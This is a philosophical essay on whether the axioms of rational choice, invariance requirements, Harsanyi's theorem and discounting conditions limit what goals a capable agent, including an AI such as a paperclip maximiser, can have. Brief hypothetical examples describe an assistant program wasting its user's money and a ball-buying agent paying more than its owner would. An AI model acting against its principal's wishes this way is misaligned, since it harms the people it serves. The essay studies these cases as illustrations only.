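In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes a man called Maurice who is choosing between visiting Rome, mountaineering and staying at home. Maurice prefers home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, but when the choice is between mountaineering and home, he prefers mountaineering. His preferences run in a circle, H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H, so they seem to violate transitivity.

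Maurice can answer that we have described his options badly. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018), he thinks staying at home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. He therefore distinguishes between staying at home after turning down Rome (H₁) and after turning down the mountains (H₂). His preferences are then H₁ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H₂, which is an ordinary ranking of four outcomes.

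### An excuse that works for everyone

This kind of answer is sometimes clearly right, so we can't forbid it. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But between the two apples, you politely take the small one. These choices also form a circle, but nothing is wrong with them. You care about what your friend gets, and the labels "big apple" and "small apple" leave that out.

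But we can excuse any pattern of preferences in the same way, if we describe each option partly by what the agent turned down to get it. Three options form three pairs, which gives six outcomes, each appearing in only one choice. Preferences can be circular only if outcomes appear in more than one choice, so no circle is possible here. Six outcomes have 720 rankings, and each of the 8 patterns of preference among the original three options, including the 2 circular ones, fits 90 of them. With ten options there are 90 outcomes, and each of the 35 trillion patterns fits some ranking. The ban on circular preferences therefore excludes none of them, whereas in the last section it excluded all but about one in ten million.

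Independence has the same problem. The best-known violation of it comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone draws one of 100 tickets, and the four lotteries pay as follows:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
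| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 but L3 to L4. Tickets 35–100 pay the same in L1 as in L2, and the same in L3 as in L4, so by independence they should make no difference to either choice. On the other 34 tickets, L1 pays the same as L3, and L2 pays the same as L4. Anyone who prefers L2 to L1 should therefore prefer L4 to L3.

These people can say that winning nothing in L1 is a different outcome from winning nothing in L3, because in L1 they would regret having turned down a certain $2,400. If we add the regret to the description, L1 and L3 no longer match on ticket 1, and the violation disappears. Some of these people may well care about that regret. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that we could explain away any violation of expected utility theory this way, and the theory would then be useless as a standard because no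 one could fail to meet it.

### Broome's conclusion

Broome concludes that transitivity constrains an agent only if some differences between outcomes are irrational to care about. He suggests two ways of building this into the theory. The first is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second is to let agents distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between two outcomes when the difference doesn't justify a preference. Broome calls such a rule a requirement of indifference.

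Either rule can make Maurice's preferences circular again. If the difference between H₁ and H₂ doesn't justify a preference, he must be indifferent between them, and his preferences become H₁ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H₂ ~ H₁ (where ~ stands for indifference), which violates transitivity. If looking like a coward is a good reason to avoid H₂, his preferences are transitive. Broome doesn't say which is true of Maurice, but argues that we can't judge whether he is rational without a view about which reasons are good ones.

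That is awkward for followers of Hume, who held that it is not unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean thinks that no preferences are ever irrational, even in combination. A moderate Humean agrees that no single preference is irrational, but thinks that some combinations are, such as circular ones. Many people who accept the axioms of expected utility but refuse to judge anyone's goals are moderate Humeans.

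A moderate Humean can't accept a requirement of indifference, because it would make a single preference, such as the preference for H₁ over H₂, irrational whatever else the agent prefers. But Broome argues that without such a requirement, she has to allow every pattern of what he calls practical preferences, which are preferences between options that someone could actually face. Nobody can offer Maurice a straight choice between H₁ and H₂, because each includes having turned down something else. Transitivity would still apply to his ranking of the two, but it would never limit what he does. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean has to become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

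Broome's argument is about rationality, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about what capable agents can want, and Bostrom's case for it doesn't depend on Hume. But defenders of the thesis who exclude circular preferences also need some way to tell when preferences are circular. If they use a requirement of indifference, they can no longer rely on the relabelling proof from the last section. Suppose an agent is indifferent between H₁ and H₂, as required, but not between H₁ and Rome. Swapping H₂ and Rome in its preferences gives an agent that is indifferent between H₁ and Rome but not between H₁ and H₂. This agent satisfies all four axioms but violates the requirement. A requirement of indifference can therefore exclude a goal because of what it is about, which the axioms alone can't do.

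### Humean replies

The philosopher James Dreier replied that we should ask Maurice what he cares about. If he prefers mountaineering to home because of how staying home would look in that choice, his preferences are rational. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences form a circle, or had noticed but didn't care about the relation between the options, they are irrational. This standard doesn't specify which differences Maurice ought to care about.

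Dreier's test is to have Maurice imagine a choice he could never face, between mountaineering and staying at home having turned down Rome. If he would rather stay at home, this shows that his dislike of looking cowardly explains the circle in his preferences. Mamou objects that the test gives the wrong answer for a woman he calls Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home. She loves Rome even more, but going there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She therefore distinguishes two ways of going to Rome but only one way of staying at home. She would still rather ski than stay at home having turned down Rome, so she fails Dreier's test even though her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's.

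Dreier could ask about every option in every context, and Mauricette would then pass. Mamou thinks this demands too much of agents, who would have to examine many impossible choices before they could claim to be rational. That seems a fair complaint about the test as a rule for people to follow. It matters less if we only want to know whether there is a fact about what Mauricette cares about, since such a fact can exist even if finding it takes a great many questions.

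Mamou replies that decision theory always starts from a description of the options and assumes that it includes everything relevant the agent cares about. If Maurice cares only about where he goes, the description with three outcomes is right and he is irrational. If he also cares about looking cowardly, the description with four outcomes is right and he is rational. He can't claim both, but decision theory isn't meant to determine which one is right. Mamou argues that moderate Humeanism is a claim about preferences under a given description, so Broome is wrong to expect it to determine which description to use. He accepts that someone might still find an argument against Humeans at the earlier stage of choosing the description.

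This reply still needs a rule about which outcomes count as the same, but the agent's own concerns can supply it. To check whether Maurice is making excuses, we could choose the description that best balances simplicity against fit with his wider set of preferences, a possibility the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions. If Maurice really hates looking like a coward, this should also affect what he does when a friend dares him to swim in a cold lake. If it affects only the one choice that would otherwise make his preferences circular, we have little reason to believe him.

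A different Humean approach replaces transitivity with a weaker standard. *Rational choice*, a philosophy paper, defines choices as rational if no sequence of them can lead to an outcome that the agent wouldn't have chosen from all those available at the start. Some circular preferences meet this standard. In the paper's example, a drinker fails it because he takes more wine over less whenever he has two options, but would choose exactly one glass if offered every amount. At a party, he is offered one glass and then, if he accepts it, a second, and he ends up with none or two. He can see for himself that something has gone wrong. But even he has an excuse if one glass chosen at the start and one glass kept by refusing a second count as different outcomes, so the weaker standard needs a rule for when outcomes count as the same, too.

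### Shah's construction

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used a similar argument against a common line of reasoning, which held that a highly capable AI would have to be coherent, would therefore maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue some goal as dangerously as a paperclip maximiser. Shah objected to the last step, because we can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility.

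A history is the full record of what has happened so far, including the agent's own actions. A deterministic policy is a rule that gives exactly one action for each history. For any such policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history in which the agent followed the policy at every step, and 0 to all others. If the agent follows the policy, it gets a utility of 1 for certain, even if chance affects the rest of the world, because it will have followed the policy in every history that might result. If there is any chance that it will depart from the policy, its expected utility is less than 1. The policy therefore maximises expected utility, and preferences based on this function satisfy all four axioms.

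We can apply this to the agent from the last section that pays its way round the money pump. It starts with A, and a trader offers it C, then B, then A again, for one cent each time. Suppose that refusing any offer ends the trading. There are four possible histories:

| What the agent does | What it ends up with | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses C | A | 0 |
| Takes C, refuses B | C, one cent poorer | 0 |
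| Takes C and B, refuses A | B, two cents poorer | 0 |
| Takes all three | A, three cents poorer | 1 |

An agent with this utility function gets what it wants for its three cents. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) compares such agents to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airlines haven't exploited her, because she wanted to see Paris. The axioms don't distinguish her from the agent in the money pump.

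Coherence arguments also don't exclude a creature that twitches on the ground, since some utility function assigns 1 to exactly those twitches. AI Impacts makes the general point that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. We therefore can't infer that an agent will pursue anything we would recognise as a goal just because its behaviour maximises some utility function. Shah accepted that people might well build AIs that pursue goals, but we would need some other reason to expect it.

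The construction also shows that a utility function is not always a final goal. We wrote the twitching creature's function by copying down what it does, so the function doesn't explain or predict anything. We also have no reason to think the creature would reach similar outcomes wherever it started, which is Armstrong's test for having a goal. If we counted every function like this as a goal, every possible behaviour would have its own goal, and the orthogonality thesis would be much less interesting.

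### Does coherence still exert a pressure?

Grace agrees that coherence doesn't logically exclude any behaviour, but she thinks this matters less than it seems to. Coherence can make some behaviour more likely without making any impossible. And an agent whose behaviour fits some utility function may still be incoherent because its actual preferences conflict.

She gives the example of an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 for a membership no better than the one it had for $5. An observer could say that the program simply likes this sequence of purchases. But if its choices are actually driven by preferences for better memberships and for saving money, which it weighs differently each time, then it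 is wasting money by its own standards. That gives both the program and its makers a reason to change it, and less wasteful programs may outcompete it.

Grace expects such changes to produce agents that are like the originals but less conflicted. A creature that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on about twelve. It is very unlikely to come to want one exact sequence of trades. Since it no longer works against itself, it will usually pursue its goals more effectively. On this view, Shah's strange utility functions are possible but rarely arise.

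The argument depends on agents having preferences that are distinct from their behaviour. To show that this makes sense, Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple agree. The comparison works because we already know what it is for a person to want to go to the sea, but it doesn't show how to find the equivalent in a machine.

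Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised a related doubt in the comments on Grace's essay. If maximising expected utility is a matter of behaviour alone, every agent does it, as Shah showed. Ngo thought the main gap in the original argument was therefore the lack of an account of what it would mean for a real agent to be coherent in some more demanding sense, rather than the lack of a probabilistic case for coherence. Grace concedes that the pressure towards coherence may not apply to a creature that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. She also says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that it evidently hasn't made human beings coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument gives us some reason to expect capable agents to waste less, but it doesn't rule out any particular preferences.

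### Counting only states or simple goals

Some of the people who discussed Shah's argument proposed to count only utility functions over states of the world, meaning snapshots that leave out how the world got there. This does give transitivity something to exclude. Suppose we see our agent make three separate choices. When it has A, it pays a cent for C, when it has C it pays a cent for B, and when it has B it pays a cent for A. Suppose too that it always picks up a free cent. If all that counts is which item it ends up with and how much money it has, then

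A ≺ C − 1¢ ≺ C ≺ B − 1¢ ≺ B ≺ A − 1¢ ≺ A.

No utility function fits this circle. (We need the free cent because otherwise the agent might simply enjoy having less money.)

But this proposal also excludes many ordinary goals. People want to keep their promises, or to reach a summit by climbing rather than by helicopter, and a snapshot of the summit may look the same either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory can accommodate moral rules, such as a rule against lying, if the description of an outcome includes the nature of the act. If we count only snapshots, we lose this option, and an agent that wants never to lie has no goal at all, although there is no obvious reason why it couldn't be highly capable.

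The other proposal is to count only simple goals. An agent that gets one of ten possible observations at each of 100 steps could receive 10^100 different sequences of observations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No physical agent could store a separate, arbitrary action for each one. Armstrong's condition that a goal must be of feasible complexity therefore already excludes most of the utility functions that Shah's construction yields. But a limit on complexity doesn't exclude strange policies that are simple, such as the circular trader's. "Always swap A for C, C for B and B for A" takes one line to write down, and the utility function that rewards following it is hardly any longer.

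A ban on circular preferences therefore excludes something only together with a rule about which outcomes count as the same. If the rule comes from what the agent itself cares about, the ban excludes no goal by its content. One of Grace's examples is a creature that values red balls at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. She says that it faces no obvious pressure from within to change, because it isn't incoherent. (Its owner might want to change it, if he refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and it then buys him one for $15 because it is Tuesday.)

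The same is true of Parfit's hedonist, who would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Monday. He also prefers mild pain on a Monday to agony on a Monday. These preferences are perfectly transitive as they stand. But suppose we add the rule that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. He must then be indifferent between agony on a Monday and agony on a Tuesday, and his preferences become circular:

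agony on Tuesday ≻ mild pain on Monday ≻ agony on Monday ~ agony on Tuesday.

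## What is left of goal space if preferences must respect a symmetry?

The hedonist's preferences are circular because of the rule that a pain is equally bad on any day of the week. This rule describes a symmetry, a transformation of outcomes that supposedly leaves their value unchanged, such as moving a pain from Monday to Tuesday or swapping two people's fortunes. Geraschenko guessed that an agent that thoroughly understands symmetry would be unable to hold some goals. We can work out mathematically which goals a given symmetry excludes without deciding whether a capable agent has to accept the symmetry.

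Symmetries come in families. If swapping Ann with Bob makes no difference to an outcome's value, and swapping Bob with Cara makes none, then making both swaps in a row makes none either. Mathematicians call a set of transformations a group if it includes the transformation that changes nothing, the result of applying any two of its members in a row, and, for each member, another that undoes it. Let gx be the outcome we get by applying the transformation g to the outcome x. An agent with the utility function u meets the invariance requirement for a group if

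u(gx) = u(x)

for every outcome x and every transformation g in the group.

The outcomes that the group can turn into one another form an orbit, and every outcome belongs to exactly one orbit. A utility function meets the requirement if and only if it gives all outcomes within each orbit the same value, so an agent can still rank the orbits however it likes.

### Four people

Suppose that Ann, Bob, Cara and Dan can each be happy or unhappy, and that outcomes differ in no other way. Then there are 2^4 = 16 outcomes. Anonymity is the requirement that preferences be invariant under the group of all 24 permutations of the four people. It means that an agent can't care which individuals are happy, only how many.

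Rearranging people never changes how many of them are happy, and we can turn any outcome into any other with the same number of happy people. So there are five orbits:

| Number of happy people | Outcomes in the orbit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 |

There are about 5.3 quadrillion ways to rank 16 outcomes if we allow ties, but only 541 ways to rank five orbits. Anonymity therefore allows only about one ranking in ten trillion.

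Unlike the axioms of rational choice, anonymity excludes some goals because of what they are about. An agent whose final goal is Ann's happiness gives a utility of 1 to the outcome in which only Ann is happy and 0 to the one in which only Bob is, although both are in the same orbit. An agent that cares about everyone but counts Ann double also violates anonymity. The axioms alone allow any of the 16 outcomes to be an agent's sole favourite, but anonymity rules out "only Ann is happy", which has to tie with the three other outcomes in which one person is happy. The relabelling proof doesn't work under anonymity, because exchanging "only Ann is happy" with "everyone is happy" in an agent's preferences would break that tie.

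Anonymity excludes favouritism, but many goals survive. If k is the number of happy people, an agent can want as many happy people as possible (u = k). It can also want as few as possible (u = −k), because wanting everyone to suffer favours no one. It can want exactly two happy people, with a utility of 1 when k = 2 and 0 otherwise. Or it can want everyone to fare alike, without caring whether they are all happy or all miserable.

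### Reversing a goal

The tyrant survives for a general reason. Suppose u meets the invariance requirement for some group. Then −u(gx) = −u(x) for every x and g, so −u meets it too, and −u ranks all outcomes in the opposite order. No invariance requirement can therefore permit a goal and exclude its opposite, so any requirement that permits a benevolent goal also permits the corresponding malevolent one.

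We could try to exclude malevolence by adding a transformation that makes every happy person unhappy and every unhappy person happy. Outcomes with no happy people then share an orbit with those with four, and outcomes with one share an orbit with those with three. This rules out wanting as few happy people as possible, but it also rules out wanting as many as possible. An agent can still want exactly two. If we keep adding transformations until the group can turn any outcome into any other, only one orbit is left, and the agent must be indifferent between all outcomes.

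The number of paperclips in the universe is also invariant under many symmetries. It stays the same if we swap two paperclips, swap two people, or move everything a mile to the left. Requiring preferences to be invariant under swapping paperclips rules out an attachment to a particular one, such as the first one the agent made, but it still allows the goal of maximising their number.

To exclude the maximiser's goal, we would have to claim that a transformation that changes the number of paperclips, such as melting them down to make staples, makes no difference to value. That is the claim that paperclips don't matter more than staples. Only someone who already believes this has a reason to accept the symmetry, so the symmetry can't be used to argue for it. Yudkowsky's reply about circular preferences, that a friendly agent and a paperclip maximiser should both still exist, therefore also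 holds for anonymity and for swapping paperclips.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi reached a much narrower result by adding a premise about what people want. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considers a moral observer, meaning anyone who ranks outcomes from a moral point of view instead of a personal one. His theorem has three premises:

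1. Each individual's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The observer's preferences satisfy them too.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

It follows that the observer's utility function W is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, plus a constant:

W = β₁U₁ + β₂U₂ + ... + βₙUₙ + γ.

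The observer doesn't have to be human. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* puts a friendly AI in that role.

We can see how the theorem works in the four-person example. Suppose that each person cares only about their own happiness and has a utility of 1 when happy and 0 when unhappy. Consider two lotteries on the toss of a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
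| Lottery 1 | Ann and Bob are happy | Nobody is happy |
| Lottery 2 | Only Ann is happy | Only Bob is happy |

Ann has an even chance of happiness in both lotteries, and so does Bob. Cara and Dan have none in either. All four are indifferent, so the observer must be indifferent as well. If the observer also satisfies anonymity, W depends only on the number of happy people, and we get

½W(2) + ½W(0) = W(1), or W(2) − W(1) = W(1) − W(0).

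The second happy person therefore adds as much as the first. If Cara is also happy in every outcome of the two lotteries, the same reasoning shows that the third happy person adds as much as the second, and if Cara and Dan both are, that the fourth adds as much as the third. So W(k) = W(0) + ck, where c is the fixed amount each happy person adds.

Requiring indifference between the two lotteries excludes most of the goals that anonymity permitted. An agent that wants exactly two happy people isn't indifferent, because it gives lottery 1 an expected utility of one half and lottery 2 an expected utility of zero. A risk-averse agent that prefers more happy people to fewer, with u = √k for k happy people, isn't indifferent either. Its expected utility is about 0.71 for lottery 1 and exactly 1 for lottery 2.

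Some people will think this excludes too much. In lottery 1, Ann and Bob always fare alike, while lottery 2 always leaves one of them happy and the other not. Someone who values equality might prefer lottery 1. Pareto indifference forbids this preference, because each person's prospects are the same in both lotteries.

Even so, anonymity and the three premises don't exclude the tyrant, because the number c can be positive, zero or negative. If c is positive, the observer wants as many happy people as possible. If it is zero, the observer is indifferent to everything, and if it is negative, the observer wants as few happy people as possible. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, count this as the first problem with the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism, because one person's welfare might count for nothing or even count against an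 outcome. The premises allow a negative c because if an observer with utility W is indifferent whenever everyone else is, so is an observer with utility −W.

To make the weights positive, we need a stronger condition, Strong Pareto. It includes Pareto indifference and adds that if nobody is worse off and at least one person is better off, the observer prefers the change. In the example, c must now be positive. Together with anonymity and the axioms, this leaves a single goal, maximizing the expected number of happy people. Its utility function can vary only in scale and zero point.

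| What a coherent observer must satisfy | Goals left in the four-person example |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | Any function of the number of happy people |
| Pareto indifference | Any weighted sum of the four people's happiness |
| Strong Pareto | Any weighted sum in which all four weights are positive |
| Anonymity and Pareto indifference | As many happy people as possible, as few as possible, or indifference to everything |
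| Anonymity and Strong Pareto | As many happy people as possible |

Anonymity is still needed to stop the observer from giving Ann a weight of ten and everyone else a weight of one. But Strong Pareto is what excludes the tyrant, because it requires the observer to want people to be better off. Even the weaker Pareto indifference excludes the paperclip maximiser, which prefers outcomes with more paperclips when nobody is better or worse off. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that Harsanyi later called the Pareto premise the "individualism postulate", which fits, because the premise already assumes that only what individuals want counts. The theorem shows how to combine people's interests, but it gives no reason to care about those interests to an agent that doesn't already.

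### Whose utility is on which scale?

Equal weights raise a problem because Ann's preferences fix her utility function only up to a choice of scale and zero point. If we multiply all her utilities by ten, the new function fits her preferences just as well, but a plain sum gives her ten times as much influence. d'Aspremont and Mongin credit Sen with a related objection, that Harsanyi's weights depend on which utility functions we start with, whereas a utilitarian's should not. We avoided this problem in the example by giving everyone a utility of 1 for being happy, which assumes that one person's happiness counts for as much as another's.

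d'Aspremont and Mongin deal with the problem by considering every utility function that fits each individual's preferences. They require the observer's ranking to depend only on the resulting lists of utilities, whatever outcomes and scales produced them. Anonymity then means that shuffling a list of utilities among the people makes no difference. Together with independence and a condition that rewards making someone better off at nobody's expense, this yields the plain sum. But anonymity now involves more than impartiality. It also assumes that a utility of 5 for Ann means the same as a utility of 5 for Bob.

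Harsanyi derived equal weights differently. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, he supposes that an impartial person chooses as if they had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place. Their expected utility is then the average of everybody's utilities. The symmetry enters through the probabilities, since unequal chances would give unequal weights. Harsanyi, however, thought the result required no further ethical assumption.

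### When only the order has to stay the same

So far we have required a transformation to leave each outcome's value unchanged. A weaker requirement is that it should leave the comparisons between outcomes unchanged:

x ≽ y if and only if gx ≽ gy.

For swaps, this turns out to be no weaker. Suppose an agent prefers "only Ann is happy" to "only Bob is happy". If we swap Ann and Bob in both outcomes, the first becomes the second and the second becomes the first. To keep the order, the agent would also have to prefer "only Bob is happy" to "only Ann is happy", which contradicts its original preference. An agent with complete preferences must therefore be indifferent. (An agent that can't compare the two outcomes could have a preferential gap between them instead.)

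The same argument works for any transformation g that brings everything back to where it started when repeated enough times. If the agent preferred x to gx, it would have to prefer gx to ggx, and so on back to x, so its preferences would be circular.

The weaker requirement permits more only when repeating a transformation never leads back to the starting point. One example comes from Harsanyi's theorem. There, d'Aspremont and Mongin prove that independence, applied to lists of people's utilities, is equivalent to a requirement of this kind. The observer's preferences must stay the same when we add any fixed amount to Ann's utility in every outcome, add a different amount to Bob's, and then multiply everybody's utilities by the same positive number. An observer who adds up utilities meets this requirement, because the additions change the total by the same amount in every outcome. An observer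 who looks only at the worst-off person does not. This observer prefers utilities of (2, 2) for Ann and Bob to (1, 5). If we add 3 to Ann's utility in both outcomes, the choice becomes (5, 2) against (4, 5), and the observer prefers the second.

### Delay and constant discounting

The other important example is delay. We can describe what happens over time as a stream x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, ...), with one entry for each period. If we put an extra entry α in front, we get the stream αx, in which everything in x happens one period later. The economist Tjalling Koopmans used the following condition, called stationarity:

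αx ≽ αy if and only if x ≽ y.

An agent that prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31, an example from HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*. The condition restricts only comparisons. It doesn't require an apple in 30 days to be worth as much as an apple today. (Delays don't form a group, because we can't move a stream to before its first period, but the condition makes sense without one.)

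Stationarity determines almost completely how an agent discounts the future. Suppose that trade-offs between some periods don't depend on what happens in the others, so that the agent's utility is a weighted sum w₁u(x₁) + w₂u(x₂) + w₃u(x₃) + ... If we put the same α in front of two streams, the first entry cancels out of the comparison, and the weights on the rest become w₂, w₃, w₄ and so on. These weights must rank every pair of streams as the old ones did, so they must be proportional to the old ones. Each weight is therefore the same multiple ρ of the one before it, and the agent maximises

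u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + ...

This is exponential discounting.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that simple postulates about an infinite future, including stationarity, imply impatience for at least some broad classes of streams. In the formula, impatience means that ρ is less than 1. The postulate of sensitivity helps explain this, because it requires that what happens in the first period can affect the ranking. If ρ is 0.9, a permanent gain of one unit per period from the second period onwards is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9 units in the first. If ρ is 1, any permanent gain, however small, adds up to infinity, so the planner in the website's example would starve the first generation to death to get it. Infinite totals also cause difficulties outside discounting.

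Koopmans's proof had technical flaws. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, point out that he never specified which streams the preferences cover, and that his axioms imply an upper and lower limit on utility that he hadn't foreseen. Their corrected theorem applies only to streams with a finite total. It also assumes that what happens far enough in the future makes little difference.

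The corrected theorem allows u to be any continuous function that isn't constant. It could measure how many paperclips exist in each period, or how much people suffer, and reversing its sign violates none of the axioms. Exponential discounting therefore doesn't restrict what an agent values in a given period, but it does exclude goals tied to a particular period, such as having a monument stand on one particular day and no other. An agent with this goal prefers a stream with the monument on only that day to one without a monument, but is indifferent between them if both are delayed by a day.

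Parfit's hedonist fails in the same way. He prefers agony on a Tuesday to mild pain on the Wednesday, but if we delay both by a day, he prefers the mild pain. A delay of exactly seven days doesn't change his preference, so he would satisfy a requirement that covered only delays of whole weeks.

### Reversals

People don't generally discount future rewards at a constant rate. *Non-hyperbolic time inconsistency* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2009) reports that the prevailing finding is decreasing impatience, meaning that the same extra delay matters less when both the earlier and the later reward are far away. Hyperbolic discounting fits this pattern. In its simplest form, a reward of V after D days is worth V/(1 + D).

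Suppose an agent that discounts in this way must choose between 100 on day 10 and 110 on day 11. On day 0, the smaller reward is worth 100/11 ≈ 9.09 and the larger one 110/12 ≈ 9.17, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. On day 10, the smaller reward is worth 100, while the larger one, still a day away, is worth 110/2 = 55. The agent now prefers the smaller reward, although it has learned nothing new and the rewards haven't changed.

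An exponential discounter never reverses its preference like this. If it multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each day of delay, the two rewards are worth about 34.9 and 34.5 on day 0, and 100 and 99 on day 10. It prefers the smaller reward both times, because the ratio of the two values stays the same.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) works out when an agent will keep to its plans. He imagines a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and can revise the plan at any moment. The weight the person gives each date is a function λ of its distance from the present. The person will stick to the original plan if the relative weights of any two future dates stay the same as those dates approach. In our example, λ(11)/λ(10) must equal λ(1)/λ(0). For the hyperbolic agent, the first ratio is 11/12 and the second is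 1/2. Strotz proves that the ratios always match only under exponential discounting, where λ(t) = k^t for some constant k. He calls this the "harmony case".

This result assumes that the weights depend on how far away a date is, not on the date itself. Strotz gives the example of looking forward to champagne on 26 September. If he gives the day extra weight because it is his birthday, that weight won't change as the day approaches, but if he gives it less weight because it is far off, the weight will probably grow.

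Someone who doesn't discount exponentially and doesn't notice the problem will typically be a spendthrift, always planning to save later. If they do notice it, according to Strotz, they can either bind themselves in advance, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, or choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out. Strotz saw nothing obviously irrational in having this inner conflict, provided the person takes it into account.

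### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

The hyperbolic agent violates stationarity, and it also changes its mind. These are separate failings, although they are easy to confuse. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties that an agent's preferences can have:

- Stationarity: at any given time, the agent's ranking of two dated rewards stays the same if we delay both equally.
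- Time invariance: the agent ranks rewards by how far away they are, and ranks them in the same way whatever day it is now.
- Time consistency: the agent's ranking of two rewards on fixed dates stays the same as time passes.

An agent can have any one of these properties without the others. One agent might discount by the date instead of the delay, dividing each reward by one plus the number of days from day 0 to the reward. It would never change its mind about day 10. Another might discount exponentially but become more patient, multiplying by 0.9 per day of delay on day 0 and by 0.95 on day 10.

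| How the agent discounts | 100 on day 10 against 110 on day 11, judged on day 0 | The same choice, judged on day 10 | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially, at 0.9 per day | 34.9 against 34.5 | 100 against 99 | All three |
| Hyperbolically, by delay | 9.09 against 9.17 | 100 against 55 | Time invariance only |
| Hyperbolically, by date | 9.09 against 9.17 | 9.09 against 9.17 | Time consistency only |
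| Exponentially, at 0.9 and later 0.95 | 34.9 against 34.5 | 100 against 104.5 | Stationarity only |

No agent in the table has exactly two of the properties, and Halevy proves that none could, because any two imply the third. Suppose, for example, that on day 0 an agent prefers 100 now to 110 tomorrow. If its preferences are time invariant, then on day 10 it will prefer 100 that day to 110 on day 11. If they are also time consistent, it already has that preference on day 0. So on day 0 it ranks the rewards the same way whether they are near or far, as stationarity requires. Strotz's result fits this pattern, since he assumed that weights depend on distance, and time consistency then required a constant rate.

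Halevy also tested which properties people have. In his main experiment, first-year students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 and various amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. In the first session, they made these choices with the $100 paid immediately and with it paid in four weeks. Four weeks later, they chose again with the $100 paid immediately. Each time, Halevy recorded how much a student had to be offered to wait the extra week. He could then check stationarity by comparing the two answers from the first session, time invariance by comparing the two answers about immediate payment, and time consistency by comparing the two answers about weeks four and five.

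Of the 117 students in the analysis, 41 had all three properties, 25 only stationarity, 15 only time consistency, 12 only time invariance and 24 none. Halevy counted about 48% of the students as time consistent when their answers had to match to the dollar, and about 60% when the answers could differ by a dollar. A second experiment with 59 students gave similar results.

The experiment shows that people's choices can satisfy one of the three properties without satisfying the others, but it is weaker evidence about what the students ultimately wanted. A student who was short of cash in week four might have demanded more money to wait, and one who at first doubted that the experimenter would pay might have preferred immediate payment. Halevy mentions both explanations, and neither involves a change in final goals.

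Time consistency excludes far fewer goals than stationarity does. The agent that wants a monument on a particular day is time consistent, since it wants the same thing all along. So is Parfit's hedonist, who doesn't change his mind about a Tuesday as it approaches.

### What does a delay move?

The philosopher Schwarz argues in *Time consistency and stationarity* that stationarity has no intuitive appeal, even as an ideal. Suppose you like an occasional glass of wine but not one every day. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, but you know you will have some in nine days. You may then prefer having wine today to having none, but prefer having none in ten days. This violates stationarity, but you won't disagree with your future self about what to drink on day 10.

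By Halevy's proof, you must therefore violate time invariance as well, even though your taste in wine hasn't changed. Schwarz explains that Halevy's definitions compare single rewards on single dates and ignore what comes before and after. They assume that the value of a glass today doesn't depend on what you drank yesterday, although Halevy denies assuming this. Koopmans's streams don't solve the problem, because they run only into the future and so leave out yesterday's glass. If we compare whole histories, including the past, time invariance and time consistency no longer imply stationarity.

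Which preferences a symmetry under delay excludes therefore depends on what we delay. The occasional drinker violates the symmetry if we delay one glass of wine and leave everything else in place. But if we delay the whole history by a day, yesterday's glass moves too, and the drinker's preferences stay the same.

Parfit's hedonist can use the same defence. Moving one pain from Monday to Tuesday changes how much he minds it. But if we delay the whole history by a day, we also delay every calendar, so a pain that fell on a Tuesday still falls on what people call a Tuesday.

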